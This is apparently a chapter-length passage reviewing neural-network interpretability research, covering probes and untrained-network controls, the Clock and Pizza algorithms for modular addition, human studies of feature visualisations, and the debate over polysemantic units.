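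We cannot infer how much a feature matters to the output from how much it varies in a layer. For example, suppose e and h are independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the hidden layer is (3e, h). The two units have variances of 9 and 1, so e accounts for 90% of the total variance. Yet a readout that multiplies the first unit by 1/3 recovers both features exactly.

Many common summaries of a layer assume that looking at it shows what the network computes. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions in which a layer varies most. In a plot of the top components, the inputs cluster clearly by the easy feature, and the hard feature has no visible influence. Looking at single units is not much better, because even those that carry information about the hard feature usually vary more with the easy one. Someone who labelled such a unit from its strongest responses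 would probably name the easy feature.

A feature's difficulty also affects comparisons between networks. In representational similarity analysis, a researcher measures how similar a network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then checks whether a second network has the same pattern of similarities. By this measure, networks that had learned both features looked very much like networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard feature did not look particularly similar to each other. When each network learned several features, networks trained only on hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier ones.

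Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found two main causes. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and the features they learn first end up with more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other cause is that a nonlinear feature can have several quite different representations. For example, these units detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, as the toy network from the first section does:

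h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The toy network gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same activations and keeps (0, 0) and (1, 1) apart, while this network gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same activations and keeps (0, 1) and (1, 0) apart. Each hidden layer loses a distinction that the other keeps, so neither can be calculated from the other. A similarity analysis would therefore rate the two networks as different.

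Lampinen and colleagues still see some use in analysing representations, since the easy feature does affect the output and networks that look similar do share part of their computation. They worry that the analysis may not give a complete understanding, because someone who doesn't already know about the hard feature may never look for it. Interventions alone do not solve this, since researchers usually use the same summaries to choose what to intervene on. Ignoring variance would not work either, because this network's output depends on only two dimensions of the layer and most of the other weak signals are noise.

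They mainly suggest starting from a full description of the system's behavior. In this experiment, that would make it easy to notice that the strong components explain only one of the two outputs, and to look for whatever produces the other. Listing everything a language model does and checking that each item has an explanation would be much harder.

### A quantity that is present but unused

The hard feature was difficult to see but mattered to the output. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found the opposite, a quantity that is easy to decode from a layer but has no detectable effect on the answer.

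They trained transformers to extract a single digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30 and a digit position D, where 0 is the last digit. The correct answer is

floor(N / B^D) mod B

where floor means rounding down, and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. Take N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1. Then B^D is 16, N / B^D is about 15.94, rounding down gives 15, and the remainder is also 15.

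Three ten-layer networks, trained from different random weights, answered correctly 99.83% of the time on unseen combinations of numbers and bases. They might be using the formula, so Darade and Thorat used linear probes to look for its intermediate steps. They measured success with R², the share of a quantity's variance that the probe predicts.

At the token that gives D, a probe recovered B^D almost perfectly in the earliest layer, and N / B^D with an R² of 0.96 two layers later. The final answer was easiest to decode late in the network, at the positions that produce the output. The quantities appeared in roughly the order a person would calculate them, which could be taken as evidence that the network follows the formula.

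These transformers read from left to right and the prompts give N, then B, then D, so only the output positions come after the D token. If the network uses the quotient stored at the D token, the output positions must read it from there. To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from the D token, in every layer, with what they would have read in another prompt, called the donor, and left everything else unchanged.

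The donors and answers in this table are my own example, for N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1. The percentages are Darade and Thorat's averages over the prompts they tested.

| Donor differs in | Example | Donor's correct answer | Network kept the original answer | Network gave the donor's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N | N = 100 | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| B | B = 10 | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| D | D = 2 | 0 | 0% | 99.84% |

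If the output positions relied on the quotient, the donor with N = 100 would have supplied 6.25 instead of 15.94 and the answer would have changed, but it never did. The only information the output positions get from the D token is which digit the prompt asks for.

Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of connections that could do the task alone. About 20% of the connections they considered were enough for 93.4% accuracy. These carried N, B and D to the output positions mostly by separate paths, which suggests that the network combines the three only at those positions.

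Training was not responsible for most of what the probe found, which partly explains why a network would calculate a quotient and not use it. The same probes recovered the intermediate quantities from the networks before training, in some cases nearly as well as afterwards. A linear model given only N, B and D predicted the quotient with an R² of 0.50, so the untrained layers were making it easier to decode. They can do this because a random network computes hundreds of nonlinear mixtures of its inputs, and a weighted sum of so many mixtures can approximate a lot of functions. Darade and Thorat add that a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation that is useful at the output may also take place at the D token, where it serves no purpose.

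Their claim is narrow. They did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, and the network may well calculate the quotient there. The result also comes from a few small networks on one task, although a five-layer network behaved the same way. The other paths were intact during the patching, so the experiment can't rule out that the quotient at the D token serves as a backup.

### Untrained networks as a control

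Probing the network before training is a simple control, and many published methods do badly on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

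Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a version of the language model BERT with random weights. They gave it sentences from film reviews and found activation patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations. But a probe could also predict the sentiment better than chance, which is harder to correct for because the activations do contain information about the sentiment.

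They therefore propose comparing a trained network with many randomised copies of it instead of with guessing. If B is now the number of copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies and the usual threshold of 0.05, a layer passes the test if at most four copies match the trained network. Every layer of the real BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none passed. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

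The test measures what training added, so a layer that fails it may still contain the information. Words like "awful" are a good guide to sentiment, and even random layers largely preserve them.

Training did improve the results in a third experiment, in which a probe on the language model Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The learned word vectors, before any further processing, gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through randomised layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomised ones at first and clearly better by the end. Most of the geographic information was therefore already in the word vectors, but someone comparing the probe only with guessing would have credited it to the later layers.

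In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. They compared trained and randomised versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used only that description to judge whether the right words were highlighted in other passages. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

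Many of the random networks' features respond to a single word or a few words, so a description that names those words is accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues could better distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how many different words activate a feature. This number tended to grow in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features become more abstract, but not in the random ones. They also mention an earlier study of networks trained on chess games, in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. How informative the random-network control is therefore depends on the data as well as the method.

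A layer's input can be harder to recover from its output when the weights are trained than when they are random. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, took 13 trained image classifiers, replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones, and measured how much of the layer's input a linear decoder could recover from its output. In 10 of the 13 classifiers, the decoder recovered less on average with the trained weights. Most of the differences were small, and the largest, for AlexNet, was about 0.10 in R². Still, some loss makes sense, because a layer that selects the information relevant to a task does not need to preserve the rest.

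### An algorithm recovered from a trained network

The best-known success involves a network that does modular addition: adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a third. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but kept getting the others wrong until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

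When Nanda and colleagues plotted activations against the two inputs, they saw regular waves. They then used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies, and found that only a handful of frequencies mattered. This led them to an algorithm that works like a clock. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and stores the position as cos(wa) and sin(wa). It then adds the angles of the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry:

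cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

An angle that goes past a full turn starts again from zero, so the network needs no separate step to compute the remainder. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

One circle would not separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is only 1/113 of a turn away from the correct one, because 14 × 8 = 112. It therefore scores 0.998 instead of 1. To separate the answers better, the network adds the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

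Nanda and colleagues tested this account. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, and when they replaced the scores with the formula's, the error on new inputs fell. Removing the five frequencies made the network do no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The number vectors also contained a sixth frequency, which the later layers hardly used, so someone who looked only at those vectors would have thought the network relied on six frequencies instead of five.

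The researchers also used the explanation to learn something about training that accuracy alone could not have shown. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and found that the circular algorithm had been growing steadily while accuracy on new inputs was still low. The sudden improvement came later, as the network lost what it had memorised.

It would be tempting to assume that any network with such circles adds in the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that this is false. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. A version with constant attention, which cannot easily multiply its inputs together, had circles too but used the midpoint between the two numbers. The horizontal position of the midpoint is

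½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the vertical position has the same form, with a sine as the last factor. The line from the centre through the midpoint depends on a + b, so it gives the answer. The distance from the centre depends on a − b, and if the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle the midpoint is the centre itself. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Pizza, because the network has to determine which slice of the circle contains the midpoint.

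The algorithm a network uses can be identified from its outputs but not from its circles. A Pizza network should be less confident about numbers that are nearly opposite each other on a circle, and the network with constant attention was. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its output scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network also had three extra circles that were clearly visible but contributed little. Those three alone gave 16.7% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the main three. Some other networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others did not use circles at all.

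Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem reconstructs a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. In the networks, each circle narrows down the possible answers, and together the circles leave only one. This shared description explains why a network needs several circles, but predicting which sums will be difficult for it requires the more detailed description that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza.

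A network can also look less interpretable than it is. Researchers had thought that similar networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number used a more obscure method, because all the frequencies seemed to be involved. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the Fourier transform the researchers had used was suited to addition but not to multiplication. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of one suitably chosen number, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. With a transform based on the exponents, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to add the exponents in much the same way as the networks trained on addition.

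### From small systems to large ones

If a method misleads people about a network that reports two features, they need a reason to trust it on a language model, and the language model's larger size does not seem to be one. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and image networks, and cite work that found them in larger models trained on more natural data. Heap and colleagues found that description scores distinguished trained networks from random ones better in small models than in large ones, so testing only small models would have made the scores look more reliable than they are.

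Successes are harder to generalize. Nanda and colleagues could test every possible input, and their network had only one task, which mathematicians already understood very well. They also knew what kind of part to look for, as Jonas and Kording had wished to. Darade and Thorat chose arithmetic because the intermediate steps in language and vision can rarely be specified precisely enough to test for. A modest change in architecture was enough to replace the Clock algorithm with the Pizza algorithm, so even a correct explanation of a small network is weak evidence about how a large one does the same task.

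These experiments also do not show how common the problems are. For example, we cannot work out from Darade and Thorat's networks how many of the quantities that probes find in language models go unused. To estimate that, researchers have to intervene on the language models themselves.

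## Experiments with human viewers

Geirhos and colleagues proved that there is no guarantee a viewer can predict a unit's activations from its most extreme ones. Viewers might still do well in practice, because they know a lot about photographs and ordinary training isn't designed to produce misleading units. Since 2020, several groups have tested whether they do by showing people what a unit responds to and asking them to predict how it will respond to something new.

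### Choosing the image a unit prefers

The standard task comes from Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They treated each channel as one unit and averaged its activations over all positions in the image. A trial works like this:

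1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit strongly on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it weakly on the other.
2. Between them are two new photographs. One activates the unit strongly and the other weakly.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they think activates the unit more, and indicates how confident they are.
4. The screen then shows the correct answer.

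Participants chose between two new images, so someone guessing would be right 50% of the time. The new images were always photographs, but the reference images were either photographs or synthetic feature visualisations. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with neural networks did the task for 45 units. They were right 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 ± 2% with photographs, where the ranges are two standard errors. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they were close to chance.

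Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had preferred synthetic images because photographs can share something incidental, such as the grass behind a dog. The grass does little harm in this task, because if dogs usually appear on grass, a viewer who wrongly thinks that a dog detector responds to grass will still usually pick the right photograph. One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too, but Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images.

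The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise in neural networks. The researchers expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference. When participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they were right 73% of the time with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image. With all 18 reference images, they were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. The result for photographs was almost the same as in the first experiment, but the result for synthetic images was ten points below the first experiment's 82%, which probably overstates how much they help.

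Borowski and colleagues found little evidence for critics' suspicion that published feature visualisations look clear because researchers pick the clearest ones. Participants did only slightly better on units chosen for being interpretable than on random ones, and the difference was not significant. Their ratings of how intuitively the synthetic images explained the photographs varied greatly and were neutral on average. When the researchers looked through the trials, they were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly, and didn't know how the participants had done it. People can apparently do well at this task even when no one can say what the unit detects.

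The researchers made the task easy because they wanted to know how much these images could help at most. For each unit, the weakly activating test photograph came from the bottom 20 of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, and the strongly activating one came from roughly the top 100.

### Predicting the effect of a change

If a test separates dogs from grass, a viewer who confuses the two should do worse on it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed such a test. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of it. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If the unit responds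 to dogs' heads, that should be the copy in which the head is still visible.

The researchers recruited crowd workers online and divided those who passed attention checks into five groups of 50. Each group saw a different kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

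All the aids helped a little, and none helped significantly more than the others, not even the blurred photographs, which directly showed the part that mattered. This is good evidence against the claim that synthetic images are especially good at showing what causes a unit to respond.

People with no reference images did better than chance because the important part of a photograph is often obvious. Zimmermann and colleagues tested simple rules that use no information about the unit. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63% correct, and so did choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied region. The best aid was therefore only about five points better than both rules. Lack of effort by the crowd workers doesn't seem to explain the small gain, since two of the researchers did every trial themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

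The test was difficult partly because a square of fixed size can't cover exactly the part of a photograph that matters, and for some photographs the two copies activated the unit almost equally. Participants tended to do better when the difference in activation was larger. They also did well on a few units, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. So people can sometimes work out what drives a unit, but for most of the units tested they did only slightly better than chance.

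### Larger and more accurate networks

GoogLeNet dates from 2014. Larger networks might have more readable units, because with more units available, fewer of them would have to respond to several unrelated things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with the standard task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They compared nine image networks with 6.8 million to 89 million weights. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

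With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. None of the other eight networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and the newest designs were slightly harder to interpret. The networks' accuracy in classifying ImageNet photographs varied far more, from about 60% to 85%. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images wherever the researchers tested both, even for a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. That network's synthetic images helped more than those of the same network with ordinary training, as earlier work had suggested, but still much less than photographs.

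Most importantly, units that were easy to predict with extreme test photographs did not necessarily remain easy when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder. For two of the networks, they kept the same reference images but chose less extreme test photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Such a photograph still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, but participants did much worse with photographs as references and little better than guessing with synthetic images. At the 95th and 85th percentiles, their performance with photographs as references fell further.

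A harder test could be unfair if a unit responds strongly to one thing and moderately to another. The researchers considered this and found that the activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, without a separate cluster of very strong responses. But a unit that responds strongly to dogs and weakly to wheels could also have a smooth distribution if its responses to both vary enough from photograph to photograph. Either way, participants had learned little about how the unit responds to the vast majority of images.

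### Solving the task without knowing what the unit detects

In the standard task, participants see images that activate a unit weakly as well as images that activate it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people could use the weakly activating images to eliminate the wrong answer. If those images all show corn and one of the test photographs does too, a participant can choose the other photograph without any idea what the unit responds to.

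They tested this by replacing the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, around rank 25,000 out of 50,000. Viewers can learn almost nothing from these images about what the unit detects, so if the task measured only their understanding of the unit, participants should have been right 50% of the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Both results were significantly above chance, with 2,480 and 1,840 trials respectively.

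Colin and colleagues concluded that scores for different networks are not comparable. In the 2023 experiment, participants had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. After subtracting the new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own and ViT-B/32 about 27 points above, so the order reverses. However, the reversal depends on subtraction being the right correction. Suppose instead that participants know the answer in a share k of trials, and do as well as the baseline b in the rest. The share of correct answers is then

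c = k + (1 − k)b, so k = (c − b) / (1 − b)

This gives a k of about 0.57 for both networks. The control therefore shows that a three-point lead means very little, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret. The main result of 2023 still largely holds, at least for these two networks, because their results are close by any of these calculations.

Whether elimination counts as cheating depends on what the task is for. A participant who rules out corn has used a true fact about the unit to help predict its activations, but could not say what the unit detects. Most people would take a score of 80% to mean that they could. The lower scores that Borowski and colleagues reported for a single strongly activating image are more informative about whether participants know what a unit detects, because those participants had no weak examples to use.

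Participants may also succeed just by matching pictures. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the human viewer with a program that measures how similar two images look. It compared both test photographs with the nine strongly activating ones and chose whichever had the closest match. Its accuracy was often as high as the test could measure. The researchers also compared its choices with those people had made for units of ResNet-50. Agreement reached 0.71 in the early layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but was lower in later layers. This would make sense if the photographs that strongly activate a unit share colours and textures in early layers, but in later layers show the same kind of object and otherwise look different. A score on the standard task doesn't show whether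 a viewer relied on colours and textures or on the kind of object.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants could not answer by ruling out a wrong option. In both, the participant sees a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate the unit, and a heat map of where the unit responds in each photograph. In the first task, participants click where they expect the unit to respond in a new photograph. In the second, they describe in their own words what the unit detects and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

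The researchers applied these tasks to features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from six vision transformers. Two of the networks were trained to classify labelled photographs (supervised training). The other four are general-purpose "foundation models". DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions. To make the networks comparable, the researchers took one photograph from each of 559 categories and selected the three features that contributed most to each network's classification of it. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

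A click where the response is average for that photograph scores 50, and a click at the strongest point scores 100. The researchers measured how well a description fits by using CLIP to compare it with crops from the strongly activating photographs. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19 on this scale and the best about 0.35. CLIP is also one of the six networks under test, but six other image-and-text models gave similar results. The agreement column shows how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

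| Network | Pointing | Fit of description | Agreement | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size, on pointing, fit and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on pointing and agreement. *Evaluating Explainable AI* had found the same mismatch between how good an explanation seems and how much it helps.

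The size of the gap depends on the heat maps, which are estimates made by hiding random parts of a photograph and recording how the response changes. When the researchers scored the same clicks with a different kind of heat map, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the smaller supervised network fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and how well the networks performed other tasks, and concluded that interpretability and capability are independent. Six networks are too few to establish this, because with so few a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant. The correlations with classification and segmentation (dividing an image into its parts) were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. These results count against the hope that more capable networks will be easier to interpret.

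All three scores correlated with how concentrated the responses were. Networks whose features respond in a small part of the image did better, with correlations from 0.82 to 0.99. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relation among individual units and found none. The new tasks may favour concentrated responses to some extent, since the measure of fit uses small crops around the strongest response. But the relation also appeared in the measure of agreement, which doesn't use crops.

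People who describe a feature correctly may also fail to predict accurately when it will activate. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked 16 people to describe two features from a sparse autoencoder and then predict how strongly each would activate in different parts of new photographs. Most people correctly identified the features as "branches" and "water". The average correlation between their predictions and the real activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. For a language model that saw only captions of the image parts, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.88.

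The researchers tested whether the language model could replace human viewers. Across 14 photographs, its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. With so few photographs and only two features, this is weak evidence that an automatic score measures what people understand.

Better pictures might help people describe what a network responds to. Ordinary feature visualisation often fills an image with repeated patterns, especially for newer networks. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts from real images that activate a unit. It then adjusts a synthetic image until the activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those for the real images, rather than making the unit's activation as strong as possible. For units inside the network, it gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response,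 so that incidental details, such as a patch of grass, have less influence.

In a study with 58 participants, people rated how well the pictures matched a given category name, rated how well pictures for inner units matched the real images that activate those units most, and described pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks, and its pictures were clearly more recognisable. For the free descriptions, the median similarity to the correct category name was more than 0.2 higher than with the other methods, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. However, Görgün and colleagues used output units for this task, and the meaning of an output unit is already known. VITAL also makes its pictures resemble strongly activating images, so it is not surprising that people found them similar. No task required people to predict a unit's activation or compared the pictures with simply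 looking at photographs.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

The best-known warning about strongly activating examples comes from a study of a language model, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took sentences from four collections of text, including Wikipedia, books and Quora questions. For each unit they examined in BERT, they found the sentences in each collection that activated it most, and people looked for what those sentences had in common. People often found a clear pattern, but in another collection, the sentences that activated the same unit most often had a different, equally clear pattern. The same thing happened with directions, which are weighted sums of a layer's activations.

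A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation along some direction is

a = 0.8s + 0.6d

where s is 1 if a sentence is about sport and d is 1 if it mentions a date, and both are otherwise 0. One viewer has a collection of questions in which some are about sport and none mentions a date. All of the strongest examples are about sport. Another viewer has a collection of history articles that never mention sport, and all of the strongest examples contain dates. The first viewer labels the direction "sport" and the second labels it "dates". Each could check the label on thousands of new sentences from their own collection and find that it predicts the activations perfectly. They would discover the mistake only by exchanging collections.

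Bolukbasi and colleagues gave two main reasons for the illusion. First, any collection of text covers only a narrow part of what people can write in English. Second, sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar activation vectors in BERT, so the few sentences that lie furthest in some direction are often close to each other and therefore similar in meaning. They would seem to share a pattern even if the direction as a whole did not represent any one thing. A pattern in the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a single meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing any interpretation on several datasets.

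The image experiments that used the standard task could not have detected this problem, because both the reference and test photographs came from ImageNet. A participant who scored 92% might have done much worse on medical scans or cartoons.

Strongly activating examples can also mislead within a single dataset, because they leave out most of it. Suppose a unit responds only to dalmatians, and a dataset of 50,000 photographs includes 20,000 of animals, 50 of which show dalmatians. Every strongly activating photograph shows an animal, so a person who sees only those will say that the description "animal" fits the unit. But the description is wrong for the other 19,950 animal photographs, which don't activate the unit at all.

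Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, pointed out that most earlier studies of descriptions had this weakness. They proposed to measure the correlation over all the photographs in the dataset:

ρ = mean of (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐσ_c)

Here aᵢ is the unit's activation on photograph i, and cᵢ is 1 if the photograph fits the description and 0 if not. The bars denote averages, and the σs denote standard deviations. If the dalmatian unit outputs 1 for a dalmatian and 0 for anything else, the description "dalmatian" scores 1 and "animal" scores 0.04.

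Having three people check a single description against every photograph would cost about $600. The researchers reduced this to 72 cents by having two people check 90 photographs. They chose mostly photographs likely to affect the result, such as those that activated the unit strongly and were rated by an image-and-text model as fitting the description. They then weighted the answers to correct for this selection. They also estimated that crowd workers make mistakes about 13% of the time and accounted for this when combining answers.

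They used this procedure to compare five automatic methods of describing units, on 100 random units from a late layer of each of two image networks. The best method had an average correlation of 0.19, and the others had between 0.12 and 0.16. A correlation of 0.19 means the description accounts for about 4% of the variation in the unit's activation. Two of the methods used large language models, as OpenAI researchers had done in 2023 to explain units in a text model. Neither did better than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because these two methods describe only the strongest activations, often in too much detail. The best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations.

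These correlations probably make the descriptions look worse than they are. Mistakes by crowd workers lower the scores, and a description that either fits or doesn't can't match an activation that varies by degrees. Each description also had to name a single concept, a serious restriction if a unit responds to several. In a preliminary test that used a model instead of human raters, one method scored 0.18 on ResNet-50 with a single concept per unit and 0.29 when it could combine several, using about four on average. Most of the variation was still unexplained.

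### From a unit's response to the network's output

Someone could do perfectly in all of these experiments without knowing what the network does with a unit's activation. In the three-unit version of the toy network, they could describe every unit correctly and still need the outgoing weights to work out the output. The easiest unit to describe, h3, has no effect on the output.

The 2021 experiment with covered photographs tested whether participants knew what affected one unit's activation, but they did not have to predict how the network would classify the photograph. Colin and colleagues selected features that mattered to the classification, which avoids wasting effort on units like h3, but they didn't ask participants how those features affected the classification. Oikarinen and colleagues note that testing descriptions of a unit's effect on the output would require a different method.

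These experiments are also hard to scale to a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with their method would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Researchers would then have a score for each unit but would still have to work out how thousands of units combine. Participants in these experiments also knew which unit to look at, whereas someone searching a model for a planted fault first has to find the units that matter.

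## What experts find when they read neurons one by one

Participants in those experiments saw at most 18 reference images per unit. Specialists can spend far longer on each unit, study its weights as well as its activations, and watch it change during training. They still disagree about what units mean. The most famous disagreement is over a unit in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

### One unit, two readings

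In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported that unit 4e:55 (number 55 in layer 4e) responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such units polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Someone reading a network unit by unit can't tell from a polysemantic unit's high activation alone which of those things is in the picture.

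*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Nick Cammarata published on 15 October 2026, argues that most of the classic evidence for neurons that mix unrelated features was a mistake. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, thinks he and his co-authors misread neuron 4e:55. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he describes opening a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and spending a few seconds wondering what one thing they might have in common. He decided that it was a V shape, which appears in cat faces and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

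Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train activate the unit and that round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the unit responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In a revision on 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V.

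The new label explains more than the old one, which gave no reason to expect a response to pool tables. But Cammarata chose it after seeing the images, so those images can't confirm it. "V shape" is also so broad that one could probably find a V between a cat's legs, in a shirt collar or in a roof. We learn little about the unit from a label that fits almost any photograph.

### Why a network might mix unrelated things

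The leading explanation for polysemantic units was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by overlapping unrelated ones. *Zoom In* had only described the phenomenon, but researchers used toy models to work out the reasoning behind it and show when a network would benefit from it.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. The concepts can be points on a circle, 72 degrees apart, with one neuron storing each point's horizontal position and the other its vertical position. A later neuron that detects a concept multiplies the two activations by that concept's coordinates, adds the results, subtracts 0.31, and applies ReLU.

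If only one concept is present, the unit that detects it has a value of 1 before the subtraction. The units for its two neighbours have 0.31, and the other two have −0.81. After the subtraction and ReLU, only the correct unit is active, so two units have stored five concepts that can still be told apart.

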